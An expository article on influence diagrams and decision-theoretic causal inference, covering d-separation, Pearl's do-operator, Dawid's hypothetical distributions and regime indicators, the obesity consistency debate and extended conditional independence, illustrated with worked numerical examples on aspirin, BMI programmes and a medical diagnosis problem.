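# Influence diagrams and incentive analysis without well-defined counterfactuals

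## Influence diagrams and three ways to ask what an action would do

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for a decision-maker's choices, the events she is unsure about and the outcomes she cares about, and its arrows show which of these are relevant to which others. Decision analysts use influence diagrams to set out a problem and compute the best choice. Statisticians use similar diagrams to reason about cause and effect, and some AI researchers use influence diagrams to work out what an automated agent could gain by observing or controlling something.

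Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, trace the diagrams to consulting work in 1973, when the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst named Miller invented the drawing convention and Ronald Howard coined the name. The founding paper is Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams*, which the journal *Decision Analysis* reprinted in 2005.

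An influence diagram looks like a picture of causes, so readers can easily assume more than a decision requires. They may assume that someone could set any variable in it from outside, or that for every action not taken, there is a fact about what would have happened if it had been. Statisticians and decision analysts disagree about how much of this a decision-maker needs to assume.

### Nodes, arrows and policies

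An influence diagram contains three kinds of node. A decision node, usually a rectangle, stands for a variable whose value the decision-maker picks. A chance node, a circle or oval, stands for a variable with a probability distribution. A utility node, often a diamond, holds a number that measures how good the outcome is.

An arrow's meaning depends on the node it points to. If it points to a chance node, the probabilities there are conditional on the variable at the arrow's tail. If it points to a utility node, the utility is a function of that variable. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the decision-maker will know the variable's value when she chooses. The arrows cannot form a loop, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph.

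Information links, the arrows into a decision node, show only what the decision maker will have observed by the time she chooses. They don't show everything the decision "depends on", because, as Shachter explains in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, everything in the diagram contributes to a good decision. When several decisions follow one another, the standard assumption is "no forgetting", meaning that at each choice she still knows her earlier choices and whatever she had observed before them.

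The decision node has no probability table. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, spell out what takes its place. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns a choice, or a distribution over choices, to each thing the agent may observe before deciding. In symbols it is π(d | pa), where d is the choice and pa stands for the values of the decision's parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The tables at the other nodes, together with a policy, yield a joint distribution over the whole graph, and from that comes the policy's expected utility:

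V(π) = E[sum of the utilities | π]

Solving the diagram means finding a policy that maximizes V. This assumes that the tables stay the same whichever policy she tries, which may not hold if somebody can predict her choice.

### From a decision tree to an influence diagram

Decision trees are older than influence diagrams, and Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, draws one medical problem both ways. A disease causes a pathological state, which causes a symptom. A physician sees whether the patient has the symptom and then decides whether to treat. One patient in ten has the disease. The pathological state occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it, and the symptom appears in 70% of patients with the pathological state and 20% of those without it. Each of the eight combinations of treatment, disease and pathological state has a utility. For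 example, treating a patient who has both the disease and the pathological state has a utility of 10, and leaving that patient untreated has a utility of 0.

Each of the tree's sixteen paths from root to tip is one complete scenario, specifying whether the symptom, treatment, state and disease are present. The physician solves the tree backwards from the tips. At each chance node she averages the utilities, weighted by the probabilities on the branches, and at each decision node she keeps the branch with the higher expected utility. The best policy is to treat exactly those patients who show the symptom, with an expected utility of 7.988.

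The tree's branches follow the order in which the physician learns things, so it needs the probability of the symptom (0.3075), then that of the state given the symptom (0.4894), then that of the disease given both (0.3721). These probabilities are awkward to get because medical knowledge runs the other way, from disease to symptom, so someone has to calculate them with Bayes' theorem before the tree can be finished.

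Converting the tree into an influence diagram means drawing each variable once instead of once per scenario. Disease points to state and state to symptom because the probabilities are available in that direction. Symptom points to treatment because the physician sees the symptom before she chooses, and this single information link represents what she knows at that point. Treatment, state and disease all point to the utility node. The numbers in the problem statement go directly into the diagram's tables.

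A solver still has to do the Bayesian arithmetic, by reversing arrows, and in Shenoy's small problem this takes 49 operations, compared with 59 for the tree. The larger gain is in size, since a tree with n two-valued variables has 2ⁿ paths, too many to draw when n is 50. According to *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), an influence diagram can represent any series of decisions that a tree can, provided that the arrows form no loop and put the decisions in a complete order over time.

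### Reading independence off the graph

Most of a diagram's content is in its missing arrows. Each missing arrow implies that one variable gives no information about another once the observer knows certain other variables. *D-separation* is the test for finding all such cases, and it is based on three small patterns.

In Shenoy's example, the disease, pathological state and symptom form a *chain*. The symptom is evidence of the disease, but only because it is evidence of the state. Observing the middle variable of a chain blocks it, so for a patient known to have the state, the probability of disease is 0.3721 with or without the symptom.

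In a *fork*, one variable points to two others. Shachter's example is a coin that somebody spins repeatedly. Many coins favour one side when spun, so the early spins are evidence about the later ones. Observing the middle variable blocks a fork too, because someone who already knew the coin's bias would learn nothing about the later spins from the early ones.

Observing a *collider*, a node where two arrows meet, opens the path through it instead of blocking it, and so does observing any of its descendants. Suppose a visitor to a friend's house starts sneezing, either because she has a cold or because she is allergic to cats and the house has one. Before she sneezed, these two possible causes were unrelated. Now evidence for one is evidence against the other. If she notices scratches on the furniture and suspects a cat, she has less reason to think that she is coming down with a cold.

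In general, a path between X and Y is active given a set Z of observed variables if every three consecutive nodes on it form either a chain or fork whose middle node is outside Z, or a collider whose middle node, or some descendant of it, is in Z. Z d-separates X and Y if no path between them is active. X and Y are then independent given Z whatever numbers are in the tables, as Everitt and colleagues note from earlier proofs. If some path is active, some numbers make X and Y dependent given Z, but others may not. In Shachter's example, a player wins a prize if two coin spins match. Each spin has an arrow to the prize, but if the coins are fair, the result of one spin alone is no evidence about whether she has won.

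The arrows in an influence diagram need not be causal. Shachter compares two graphs of a fuel tank, its gauge and a mission that requires a full tank. In one graph, the tank points to the gauge and to the mission. In the other, the gauge points to the tank and the tank to the mission. Both graphs imply only that the gauge and the mission are independent given the tank, so observation alone can't distinguish them. Tampering with the gauge could, because if the arrow from gauge to tank were causal, pushing the needle to "full" would fill the tank. Everitt and colleagues use the name *causal influence diagram* for a diagram whose arrows are all causal.

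### The aspirin problem

Philip Dawid, a statistician at Cambridge, has built an account of causality on decision theory, and his standing example is a headache. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021) the sufferer wonders whether to take two aspirins, and the outcome is the logarithm of the time until the headache goes, with a normal distribution whose mean depends on the treatment. A cruder version with made-up numbers is easier to compute with. Suppose that half of all headaches are evening headaches and half are morning ones, and that evening headaches are harder to shift. (Dawid uses the same contrast when he discusses whose past headaches are comparable with one's own.) The chances of relief within an hour are:

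| Type of headache | Share | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Morning | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The diagram has four nodes: the decision whether to take aspirin, a chance node for the type of headache, a chance node for relief, and a utility node worth 1 for relief and 0 otherwise. The decision and the headache type both point to relief, and relief points to utility. No link runs from type to the decision, so the sufferer has to choose without knowing which type she has. "Evening" can stand for any feature she can't check, since she would normally know the time of day.

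Her chance of relief with aspirin is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60. Without it, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. She should take the aspirin.

Adding the information link would give her four deterministic policies instead of two, since she could treat one type and not the other. An information link raises expected utility only if it changes a choice, and here it doesn't, because aspirin is better for both types. Suppose, however, that the tablets also upset her stomach, which lowers her utility by 0.15. Without knowing the type, she still takes them, for an expected utility of 0.45 against 0.40. If she knows the type, she takes them in the evening (0.35 against 0.20) but not in the morning (0.55 against 0.60), which raises her expected utility to 0.475.

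Type and aspirin are d-separated as long as nobody has observed relief, because the only path between them runs through a collider. This separation is harder to interpret than it was for the sneezing visitor, because the decision has no probability distribution. "Type is independent of aspirin" therefore has no meaning in ordinary probability theory without an extension of conditional independence.

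### Seeing, doing and imagining

"Does aspirin help?" can mean at least three things. How probable is relief, given that we saw somebody take aspirin? How probable would relief be if she were to take it? If she did not take it and her head still hurts, would it have helped? *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) lists such questions under seeing, doing and imagining, following a hierarchy that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

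Seeing and doing can give opposite answers about which treatment is better, as in Park and Lee's example of a clinic. Each patient has a number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that rises with age. The physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, those with u of at least 0.8, and treatment 1 to everybody else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if u is below 0.4. The threshold for treatment 1 is lower by an amount that Park and Lee leave open. We use 0.2 here, so a patient on treatment 1 recovers only if u is below 0.2. In the clinic's records, a quarter of the patients on treatment 1 recovered and none of those on treatment 0 did. Yet 40% of patients would recover if the clinic gave everybody treatment 0, and only 20% would if it gave everybody treatment 1. Treatment 0 looks worse in the records because the patients who got it were too old to recover on either treatment.

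Pearl's *do-operator* distinguishes the two questions in notation. P(recovery | treatment = 1) is the recovery rate among patients observed to get treatment 1. P(recovery | do(treatment = 1)) is the rate if someone imposed treatment 1 on all of them. We compute it by replacing whatever normally determines the treatment with the constant 1 (in the graph, cutting the arrows into that node) and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. This calculation does not refer to what would have happened otherwise. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) states that the operator describes a conceptual situation, one that may yet come about, and needs no counterfactuals. The operator does assume that someone could impose the treatment without disturbing the rest.

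The figures of 0.60 and 0.40 in the aspirin problem are answers to the question about doing. The rates in records of past headaches could be quite different, depending on who took aspirin.

Choosing an action requires only the answers about doing, as Dawid argues. For each action a the sufferer is considering, she has a probability distribution P_a over what would follow if she performed it. Dawid calls P_a *hypothetical* because it rests on the hypothesis that she performs a. If L(y) is her loss from outcome y, she should take the action with the smallest expected loss under its own P_a. Whatever the loss function, the calculation uses no probabilities except the distributions P_a. Past cases matter only as evidence about these distributions.

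The argument also covers actions that don't affect the uncertain event. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella assigns the same probability to rain either way, and only the loss differs. Dawid doubts that such a problem should be called causal, but it is solved the same way.

Many statisticians call P_a a "counterfactual distribution". In the article's preprint, Dawid (2020) objects that it contradicts no known fact, since it concerns a new case that nobody has treated yet. The objection is substantive because a real counterfactual needs further structure.

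The usual way to supply that structure is a model of *potential outcomes*. Each headache has two: Y₁, what happens with aspirin, and Y₀, what happens without it. Both exist from the start, and the treatment determines which one becomes actual, so nobody observes both. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) shows that Y₁ need not coincide with the outcome under do(aspirin). Under the usual assumptions, a comparison of potential outcomes holds a person's recorded characteristics fixed, whereas an intervention lets them change if they depend on the treatment. Researchers often treat Y₁ and the outcome under do(aspirin) as the same, but doing so requires a justification.

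In terms of potential outcomes, the question about imagining concerns the pair: of the untreated headaches that did not clear (Y₀ = no relief), how many would have cleared with aspirin (Y₁ = relief)? The hypothetical distributions do not determine the answer. Take 100 evening headaches, of which 20 would clear untreated and 50 would clear with aspirin. If the 20 are all among the 50, aspirin would have cured 30 of the 80 that did not clear untreated, or 37.5%. If the two groups do not overlap, because aspirin prevents some recoveries and causes others, it would have cured 50 of the 80, or 62.5%. Dawid (2014) makes the same point with his normal distributions in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*. The correlation between the two potential outcomes can take any value without changing either hypothetical distribution, and data can never identify it.

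The answer can matter a lot in a lawsuit, where a court wants to know whether a drug caused one patient's injury. Dawid accepts that some form of counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable there. But the answer makes no difference to someone with a new evening headache who cares only about the relief she actually gets, because she is comparing a 0.5 chance of relief with a 0.2 chance whether the true figure is 37.5% or 62.5%.

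## Variables and actions without well-defined counterfactuals

The question about the evening headaches had no definite answer because nobody can observe the same headache both treated and untreated. Other counterfactuals are indefinite for different reasons. "If she had weighed less" leaves open how she would have lost the weight, and "if he had been born a woman" may not describe anything anyone could bring about. These gaps matter a great deal to some researchers but less to a decision-maker, who can limit herself to the actions she could take.

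### One body weight, several ways to reach it

Epidemiologists have argued about the weight example for years. Many observational studies estimated that obesity strongly raises the death rate. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objected that the researchers had not specified which interventions on body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) they were comparing. Different ways of changing a person's BMI may lead to different risks of death, even if the resulting BMI is the same.

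Their objection concerns an assumption called *consistency*. Suppose Y₂₅ is the outcome a person would have with a BMI of 25. Consistency requires that anyone who actually has a BMI of 25 has the outcome Y₂₅. But if diet and surgery would each bring a person's BMI to 25, and only the surgery would kill them, Y₂₅ has no single value for that person. Statisticians say such a case has multiple versions of treatment.

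Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that people with a BMI of 35 have a 10% risk of dying within ten years if nothing changes. Diet, exercise and surgery would each bring them to 25, but the risk would then be 8% after dieting, 6% after exercise and 11% after surgery, because some patients die of the operation. Suppose also that these risks are the same for everybody. If a share q_k of people use method k, and the risk with that method is r_k, the overall risk is the sum of q_k × r_k. Three health programmes that all bring everybody to a BMI of 25 could then have quite different results:

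| Programme | Diet | Exercise | Surgery | Risk of death | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym vouchers | 30% | 60% | 10% | 7.1% | −2.9 points |
| Dietary advice | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8.1% | −1.9 points |
| Subsidised surgery | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10.2% | +0.2 points |

Each figure in the last column could equally well be called "the effect of lowering BMI from 35 to 25", but some imply that it saves lives and others that it doesn't. Comparing people with BMIs of 25 and 35 in a survey would give another figure. It need not match the result of any programme, because the people with a BMI of 25 include many who were never heavier and some who lost weight because they were ill.

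Hernán returned to the subject in *Does Water Kill?* (2016). Nobody can answer the title question as it stands, because people die from drinking too much water, drinking too little and drowning. He proposes specifying the intervention in more detail until the remaining vagueness no longer matters. His argument is strongest when someone has to act. A health service can only fund programmes, not order people to have a BMI of 25, and an estimate that corresponds to none of those programmes is a poor guide to which one to fund.

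Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, agrees that diet and exercise have different results, but attributes the difference to their side effects. By do(obesity = x) he means an idealised change that leaves intact the bodily processes that respond to obesity. Harm done by an operation therefore counts as an effect of surgery, not of obesity. Pearl grants that BMI is a crude measure and that a proper description of obesity would list many bodily characteristics, but he denies that the difficulty of measuring them makes their effect undefined. In his theory, consistency always holds because it follows from the definition of a counterfactual.

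In the made-up example, the lower BMI might itself reduce the risk by 2 points. Diet would then have no side effects, exercise would reduce the risk by another 2 points by improving fitness, and surgery would raise it by 3. But the three risks would be the same if the lower BMI reduced the risk by 3 points, diet raised it by 1, exercise reduced it by another 1 and surgery raised it by 4. We can't tell which division is right from the three risks alone, without biological knowledge or further experiments.

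Pearl's best reason for trying to isolate a variable's own effect is that this effect carries over to new circumstances. Researchers can vary cigarette advertising more easily than smoking, but they still want to know what smoking does to the lungs, because the biology is much the same everywhere, while responses to advertising differ between cultures. Similarly, if a health service knew what a lower BMI does by itself and what side effects a new slimming drug has, it could estimate the drug's benefit before anyone had run a ten-year trial.

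Pearl overstates this when he says he would turn down a miracle drug that reduced obesity if obesity had no effect on anything he cared about. Turning it down would be right only if the drug did nothing else of value. Exercise, for example, could lengthen people's lives even if losing weight did not.

His example of tyre pressure is more helpful. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas. Yet drivers can talk sensibly about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is, because the ride depends almost entirely on the pressure, however they changed it. Multiple versions are harmless when the outcome depends only on the value reached. Hernán and Taubman object that BMI is not like this. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made the related objection that real policies usually change many things at once. Pearl replied that his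 methods can handle such policies as long as the model describes everything they change, so a health service needs that description on either view.

### Attributes that nobody can assign

Some variables may have no possible intervention. According to VandenBroucke (2012), the statistician Paul Holland proposed in 1986 that there is no causation without manipulation. On this view, a cause must be something that the same person could have had or not had, such as a treatment in an experiment. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, requires that both alternatives were possible for that individual at the time of assignment. It would be odd, for example, to ask how a man would be faring if he had a gynaecological disease. In most contexts, sex, race, age and genotype do not meet this requirement either.

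Pearl rejects the test, arguing that sex is a cause because hormone levels and height respond to it, whether or not anyone could change it. Some epidemiologists also object to the restriction. Sander Greenland argued that sex, race and socioeconomic status count as causes only if someone can recast them as alternative actions. Susser and Schwartz (2005), in *Are social causes so different from all other causes?*, replied that he had no good reason to single out social conditions, since similar problems affect every exposure in observational studies. The obesity dispute supports Susser and Schwartz. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, which also criticises the restriction, traces it partly to a practical definition from 1957, on which a factor causes a disease if reducing people's exposure to it makes the disease less common. That definition suits public health officials but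 was never meant to cover everything a biologist might want to explain.

Recasting an attribute as an action usually narrows the question. "Would she have got the job if she had been a man?" might become "Would she have got it if the application had carried a man's name?" An experimenter can answer the second question by changing names on applications. But the answer leaves out any way being a woman had already affected her schooling or earlier jobs.

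Most decisions don't require settling whether such attributes are causes. Suppose that drug A relieves 70% of women and 40% of men, while drug B relieves 50% of each. In the influence diagram, sex is a chance variable with an information link to the doctor's choice. The doctor should give A to women and B to men, which relieves 60% of her patients if half of them are women, compared with 55% if everybody gets A. She needs to know how often each drug works in each sex, but not how a male patient would have responded if he had been a woman.

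### Two outcomes that nobody sees together

Someone with a headache can easily take aspirin or not, and the instructions on the packet make the action fairly definite. Even so, we observe only one of the two potential outcomes for each headache. In the aspirin problem, the chance of relief was 0.6 with aspirin and 0.4 without it, but these probabilities alone don't determine what share of headaches would clear only with aspirin.

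Let a be the share that would clear either way, b the share that would clear only with aspirin, c the share that would clear only without it, and d the share that would not clear in either case. The known chances imply that

a + b = 0.6 and a + c = 0.4.

The four shares must also add up to 1, so b = 0.6 − a, c = 0.4 − a and, with these numbers, d = a. Since no share can be negative, a can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and b anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The middle column below shows the case where the two potential outcomes are statistically independent.

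| Headaches, out of 100 | Greatest overlap | Independent | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear either way | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Clear only with aspirin | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| Clear only without aspirin | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| Clear in neither case | 40 | 24 | 0 |

More information can narrow the range. The share of evening headaches that clear only with aspirin was between 0.3 and 0.5. For morning headaches (0.7 clear with aspirin, 0.6 without), it is between 0.1 and 0.4. With equal numbers of each, the overall share is between 0.2 and 0.45. To get a single figure, the sufferer would need a further assumption. For example, if aspirin never stops a headache from clearing, c is 0 and b is exactly 0.2.

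But she doesn't need a single figure to decide. She gets relief in a + b = 0.6 of cases with aspirin and a + c = 0.4 without it, so the advantage of aspirin is b − c = 0.2 in every column. With other utilities, the advantage would still be the same in every column, because each action's expected utility depends only on its own hypothetical distribution. The overlap could matter only if she cared about the pair of outcomes itself, for instance if she thought it especially bad for aspirin to prevent a recovery that would have happened without it.

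### Dawid's argument and the replies

Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, made a general case against potential outcomes. Researchers' conclusions may depend on assumptions about counterfactual outcomes that nobody can check, because nobody can observe those outcomes. He concluded that counterfactual arguments are unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting what a treatment will do. He proposed a principle, which he called Jeffreys's Law, that models no observation could tell apart should lead to the same inferences. The three columns above are such models. They give the same answer about whether to take aspirin but different answers about how many headaches it cures, so the principle allows the first inference and rules out the second.

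A researcher can make such an assumption without noticing, as an equation from Dawid's later overview shows. Let Y be the logarithm of the time until a headache clears, and write

Y = μ_x + E,

where μ_x is the average for treatment x and E is a random error with variance σ². This looks like another way of writing two normal distributions with different averages. But if E has the same value whichever treatment the sufferer chooses, aspirin changes Y by exactly μ₁ − μ₀ for every headache. If each treatment has its own error instead, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the change varies from one headache to another with variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). That can be anything from 0 to 4σ², and the two distributions stay the same throughout.

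Dawid also accused users of potential outcomes of *fatalism*, meaning that they treat a person's responses as fixed attributes, settled before anyone chooses a treatment. A headache treated with aspirin at noon may clear by one o'clock or persist because of noise in the street. Dawid's hypothetical distribution for aspirin includes that uncertainty without requiring the response to exist in advance. His complaint also applies to a common way of analysing trials in which some patients ignore their instructions. Statisticians sort patients by what they would do under each instruction, for example into those who would always comply and those who would always do the opposite, although each patient receives only one instruction.

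Pearl (2000), one of nine discussants whose comments the journal published, agreed in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* that fixed responses sound fatalistic if they belong to a person. He attached them to the person's complete circumstances, including whatever happens after the treatment, so that nobody is doomed to respond in a certain way. Given those circumstances, he argued, relief can depend on treatment in only four ways, the four rows of the table above, and chance reflects our ignorance of the circumstances. This account requires that complete circumstances would determine the outcome, and Dawid regards the variable that stands for them as usually somewhat imaginary, with no observable counterpart.

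Pearl also argued that relying on untestable assumptions does no harm if a conclusion has no practical consequences, and that if it does have them, people can test the assumptions by seeing whether the resulting decisions turn out well. For aspirin, he suggested following people over several headaches to see whether those it had helped once were more likely than average to benefit the next time. As he acknowledged, this assumes that a person's characteristics don't change between headaches. If instead each new headache had the same 0.6 and 0.4 chances of relief for everybody, whatever had happened before, past relief would predict nothing and the results would fit all three columns equally well. Pearl's experiment can't reveal both potential outcomes of one headache, although it can reveal lasting differences between people.

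Pearl's defence of counterfactuals as a tool is more persuasive. Mathematicians use imaginary numbers to prove facts about real ones, and Pearl thought that banning unobservable quantities from the intermediate steps of a causal calculation was as unreasonable as banning imaginary numbers from those proofs. He pointed out that Dawid accepted the known bounds on a treatment's effect in trials where patients disobey instructions. Yet the extreme cases that attain those bounds consist of exactly the fixed types of patient that Dawid called fatalistic. Two other discussants, Greenland and James Robins, conceded that counterfactuals are somewhat vague, but thought this reflected the vagueness of the causal questions researchers ask.

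Some people on each side considered the gap small. Greenland (2005), in *Author's response to comments on "Epidemiologic Measures and Policy Formulation"*, called Dawid a moderate whose devices are "isomorphic to counterfactuals" and differ mostly in labelling and emphasis. Greenland contrasted Dawid with Glenn Shafer, another discussant, who confirms in Shafer (2001), *Comments on "Estimating Causal Effects" by Maldonado and Greenland*, that he rejects counterfactuals as a foundation. Greenland is right about each action taken separately, because renaming Dawid's P₁ "the distribution of Y₁" changes no decision. He is wrong about Y₁ and Y₀ taken together, because nothing in Dawid's model corresponds to the correlation between them.

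### A distribution for each action under consideration

Even seeing both potential outcomes would not be enough to predict a new case. Battey and Edgar, in *Treatment Effect*, imagine that a statistician could observe everybody both with and without a treatment. In one of their examples, the treatment adds a fixed amount to the rate at which some event occurs. If it adds 2 events a year, someone who would otherwise have 0.1 a year waits an average of under six months for the first event instead of 10 years, a 21-fold change. For someone who would otherwise have 20 a year, the average wait changes by a factor of only 1.1. An average of these individual changes therefore depends on who was in the sample, and it may be badly wrong for anyone else. The added rate of 2 is the same for a new patient, so combining it with her own untreated rate gives the distribution of her waiting time with and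 without the treatment.

She needs these two distributions for her decision. Dawid uses *regime* for a set of circumstances under which outcomes arise, such as "she takes aspirin", "she takes nothing" or "nobody intervenes". A decision-maker must be able to assign a distribution to the outcome under each regime she is considering. (An agent who can predict her own choice may find even this difficult.) She does not need to assume that anyone could set every other variable in her diagram, or that each case has a fixed outcome under every action.

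She still has to describe her actions well enough to assign the distributions. In the example above, "offer gym vouchers" is described well enough, unlike "lower everybody's BMI to 25", because the shares of people who would diet, exercise or have surgery are among the offer's effects. The health service doesn't have to know those shares for certain. Suppose it thinks that subsidised surgery is equally likely to produce the mix in the table, with a 10.2% risk of death, or a mix of 40% diet, 20% exercise and 40% surgery, with a risk of 8.8%. Its overall risk estimate for the subsidy is then 9.5%, which is better than doing nothing (10%) but worse than gym vouchers (7.1%). Records of past patients can improve these estimates only if the service has reason to think that people who lost weight on their own resemble those who would take up its offer.

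## Independence statements about variables that have no probabilities

Statisticians can write the required resemblance between past cases and new ones as a conditional independence. One of the variables in it has no probability distribution, so the statement needs a wider definition of independence, as does "type is independent of aspirin" in the headache problem. Constantinou and Dawid (2017) gave one in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*.

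### The regime indicator

Let T be 1 if the sufferer takes aspirin and 0 if she doesn't, and let Y be relief within an hour. Dawid adds a *regime indicator*, F_T, with three values:

- F_T = 1: somebody makes her take aspirin.
- F_T = 0: somebody makes her go without.
- F_T = ∅, the *idle* regime: nobody intervenes, and T takes whatever value it normally would.

Each value of F_T has its own joint distribution for T and Y. T is constant in the two forced regimes and random in the idle one. F_T is not random, so the idle regime needs no probability. Dawid compares F_T to a statistical parameter, such as the unknown mean of a population, because it only labels which distribution applies. According to Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, the distributions need not share a probability space, which is why Dawid's model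 has no correlation between the two potential outcomes. Pearl used explicit variables of this kind in 1993 but soon largely gave them up, which puzzled Dawid.

The simplest statement that would make records useful is

Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T,

which reads "Y is independent of F_T given T". Anyone who knows which treatment the sufferer had can then ignore whether she chose it or somebody imposed it. Since T = 1 can occur only in the idle regime and the regime that forces aspirin, and similarly for T = 0, the statement amounts to two equalities:

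P(Y | F_T = 1) = P(Y | T = 1, F_T = ∅)

P(Y | F_T = 0) = P(Y | T = 0, F_T = ∅)

The left-hand sides are the hypothetical distributions she needs for her decision. The right-hand sides are proportions that she could look up.

In the aspirin problem, the chance of relief was 0.60 with aspirin and 0.40 without. Suppose that in the idle regime people take aspirin for 80% of evening headaches, which are hard to relieve, but only 20% of morning ones. Then 80% of the treated headaches are evening headaches, so the recorded rate of relief with aspirin is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. Without aspirin it is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52.

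| Chance of relief | Aspirin | No aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Forced regimes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Idle regime | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Both equalities fail, and anyone relying on the records would think aspirin almost useless. But in every regime, the chances are 0.5 and 0.2 among evening headaches, and 0.7 and 0.6 among morning headaches. So if U is the type of headache, then Y ⊥⊥ F_T | (T, U) is true even though Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T is false.

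These statements only compare distributions and don't explain why they agree, which Richardson and Robins consider a weakness. In their example, a manufacturer finds in a survey that regular users of its dietary supplement have lower "bad" cholesterol than other people. It hires a company to run a trial and makes clear that it wants the same result, so the company alters the software that measures cholesterol until the trial agrees with the survey. Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T is now true, even if the users were healthier to begin with. Richardson and Robins object that the regime indicator alone can't distinguish this from an honest trial that confirms an unbiased survey. They want a further variable, for the treatment each person would have had anyway, to distinguish the two cases.

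They are right that the statement doesn't reveal the fraud. But a customer deciding whether to buy the supplement is not in the trial's regime, because nobody will use the altered software on her. She needs the equality to hold in a regime where she takes the supplement and nobody tampers with the measurements. The equality generally won't hold there if the users were healthier to begin with.

### Independence with and without probabilities

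Constantinou and Dawid build their definition from two existing kinds of independence, one for variables that all have probabilities and one for variables that have none.

Among chance variables, X is independent of Y given Z if somebody who knows Z can predict X equally well with or without Y. Formally, for every event A concerning X there must be a function w, depending on Z alone, such that

P(X in A | Y, Z) = w(Z)

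with probability 1. For disease and symptom in Shenoy's medical problem, w is 0.3721 if the pathological state is present and 0.0255 if it is absent. The phrase "with probability 1" allows the equation to fail at values of Y and Z that never occur.

*Variation independence* is the corresponding idea without probabilities. Instead of asking how likely each value of X is, it asks which values are possible. If R(X | z) is the set of values X can take when Z = z, then X is variation independent of Y given Z if

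R(X | y, z) = R(X | z)

for every pair y and z that can occur together. Learning Y does not narrow the range of X any further.

The instructions on a packet of tablets might allow children nothing or half a tablet in the morning, and the same choice in the evening, while adults may take nothing or a whole tablet each time. The morning and evening doses are not variation independent, because half a tablet in the morning means that the patient is a child, which rules out a whole tablet in the evening. Given the patient's age group, the doses are variation independent, because neither restricts the other.

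Variation independence is much weaker than independence in probability. If most adults who took a tablet in the morning took none in the evening, the two doses would be strongly correlated, but they would still be variation independent given age group as long as every combination remained possible. Constantinou and Dawid make the same point about unknown parameters. A statistician who assigns no probabilities to two parameters can still observe that neither restricts the other, whereas a Bayesian who gives them a joint distribution must make the stronger assumption that they are independent under it.

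### One function for every regime

The two kinds of independence obey the same basic rules, which encouraged Constantinou and Dawid to combine them. They start with a set of regimes. Each regime σ has its own distribution P_σ over the chance variables, and E_σ is the expectation under P_σ. A decision variable is any function of the regime, so its value gives full or partial information about which regime is operating.

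Let X, Y and Z be chance variables, and let Θ and Φ be decision variables that together determine the regime. *Extended conditional independence*, written X ⊥⊥ (Y, Θ) | (Z, Φ), means the following. For every value φ of Φ and every bounded function h of X, there is a function w_φ such that

E_σ{h(X) | Y, Z} = w_φ(Z), with probability 1 under P_σ,

in every regime σ where Φ = φ. (The functions must also be measurable, a technical condition that ordinary examples satisfy.) Considering every h is a way of covering the whole distribution of X. For relief, it is enough to let h be 1 if the headache clears and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected value a probability.

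The same w_φ must work in all these regimes. In the aspirin problem, the function that gives 0.5 and 0.2 for evening headaches and 0.7 and 0.6 for morning ones works in all three regimes, so Y ⊥⊥ F_T | (T, U) holds. If type is left out, no function works in all three, because w(1) would have to be 0.60 to match the regime that forces aspirin and 0.54 to match the idle regime.

Θ and Φ must together determine the regime because otherwise there is no single distribution to refer to. Suppose that the sufferer can also drink coffee, and that her chance of relief is 0.4 with neither, 0.6 with aspirin alone, 0.5 with coffee alone and 0.7 with both. "Her chance of relief if she takes aspirin" could then mean 0.6 or 0.7. If coffee were a chance variable, she could average the two figures using the probability that she drinks it, but coffee is a decision variable and has no such probability. The statement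 "relief is independent of coffee given aspirin" has a definite meaning because it mentions both decisions, and it is false because 0.6 and 0.7 differ.

Some authors still omit decision variables from the conditioning set as a shorthand. In *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026), an independence statement that omits an intervention variable this way must hold for every value of that variable. The paper remarks that we are in a sense always conditioning on these variables, since they never take values at random.

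The order of the terms also matters. X must be a chance variable because the equation is about its expected value. To put a decision variable in that position, Constantinou and Dawid use variation independence. In the simplest case, two decision variables are independent given Z if, for each value z, they are variation independent among the regimes that give z a positive probability.

This can produce the same effect as a collider. The sufferer may combine aspirin and coffee however she likes, so neither choice restricts the other. But suppose an upset stomach can happen only if she has had at least one of them. If we learn that her stomach is upset, we can rule out the regime with neither. If we then learn that she took no aspirin, we can conclude that she drank coffee, although neither choice has a probability.

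### Events that never happen in one regime

A conditional expectation is determined only at values of the conditioning variable that can occur. Any function that is correct at those values is a *version* of it, and two versions may differ wherever the probability is zero. These differences are harmless within one regime but can cause trouble when there are several, because an event that never happens in one regime may be certain in another.

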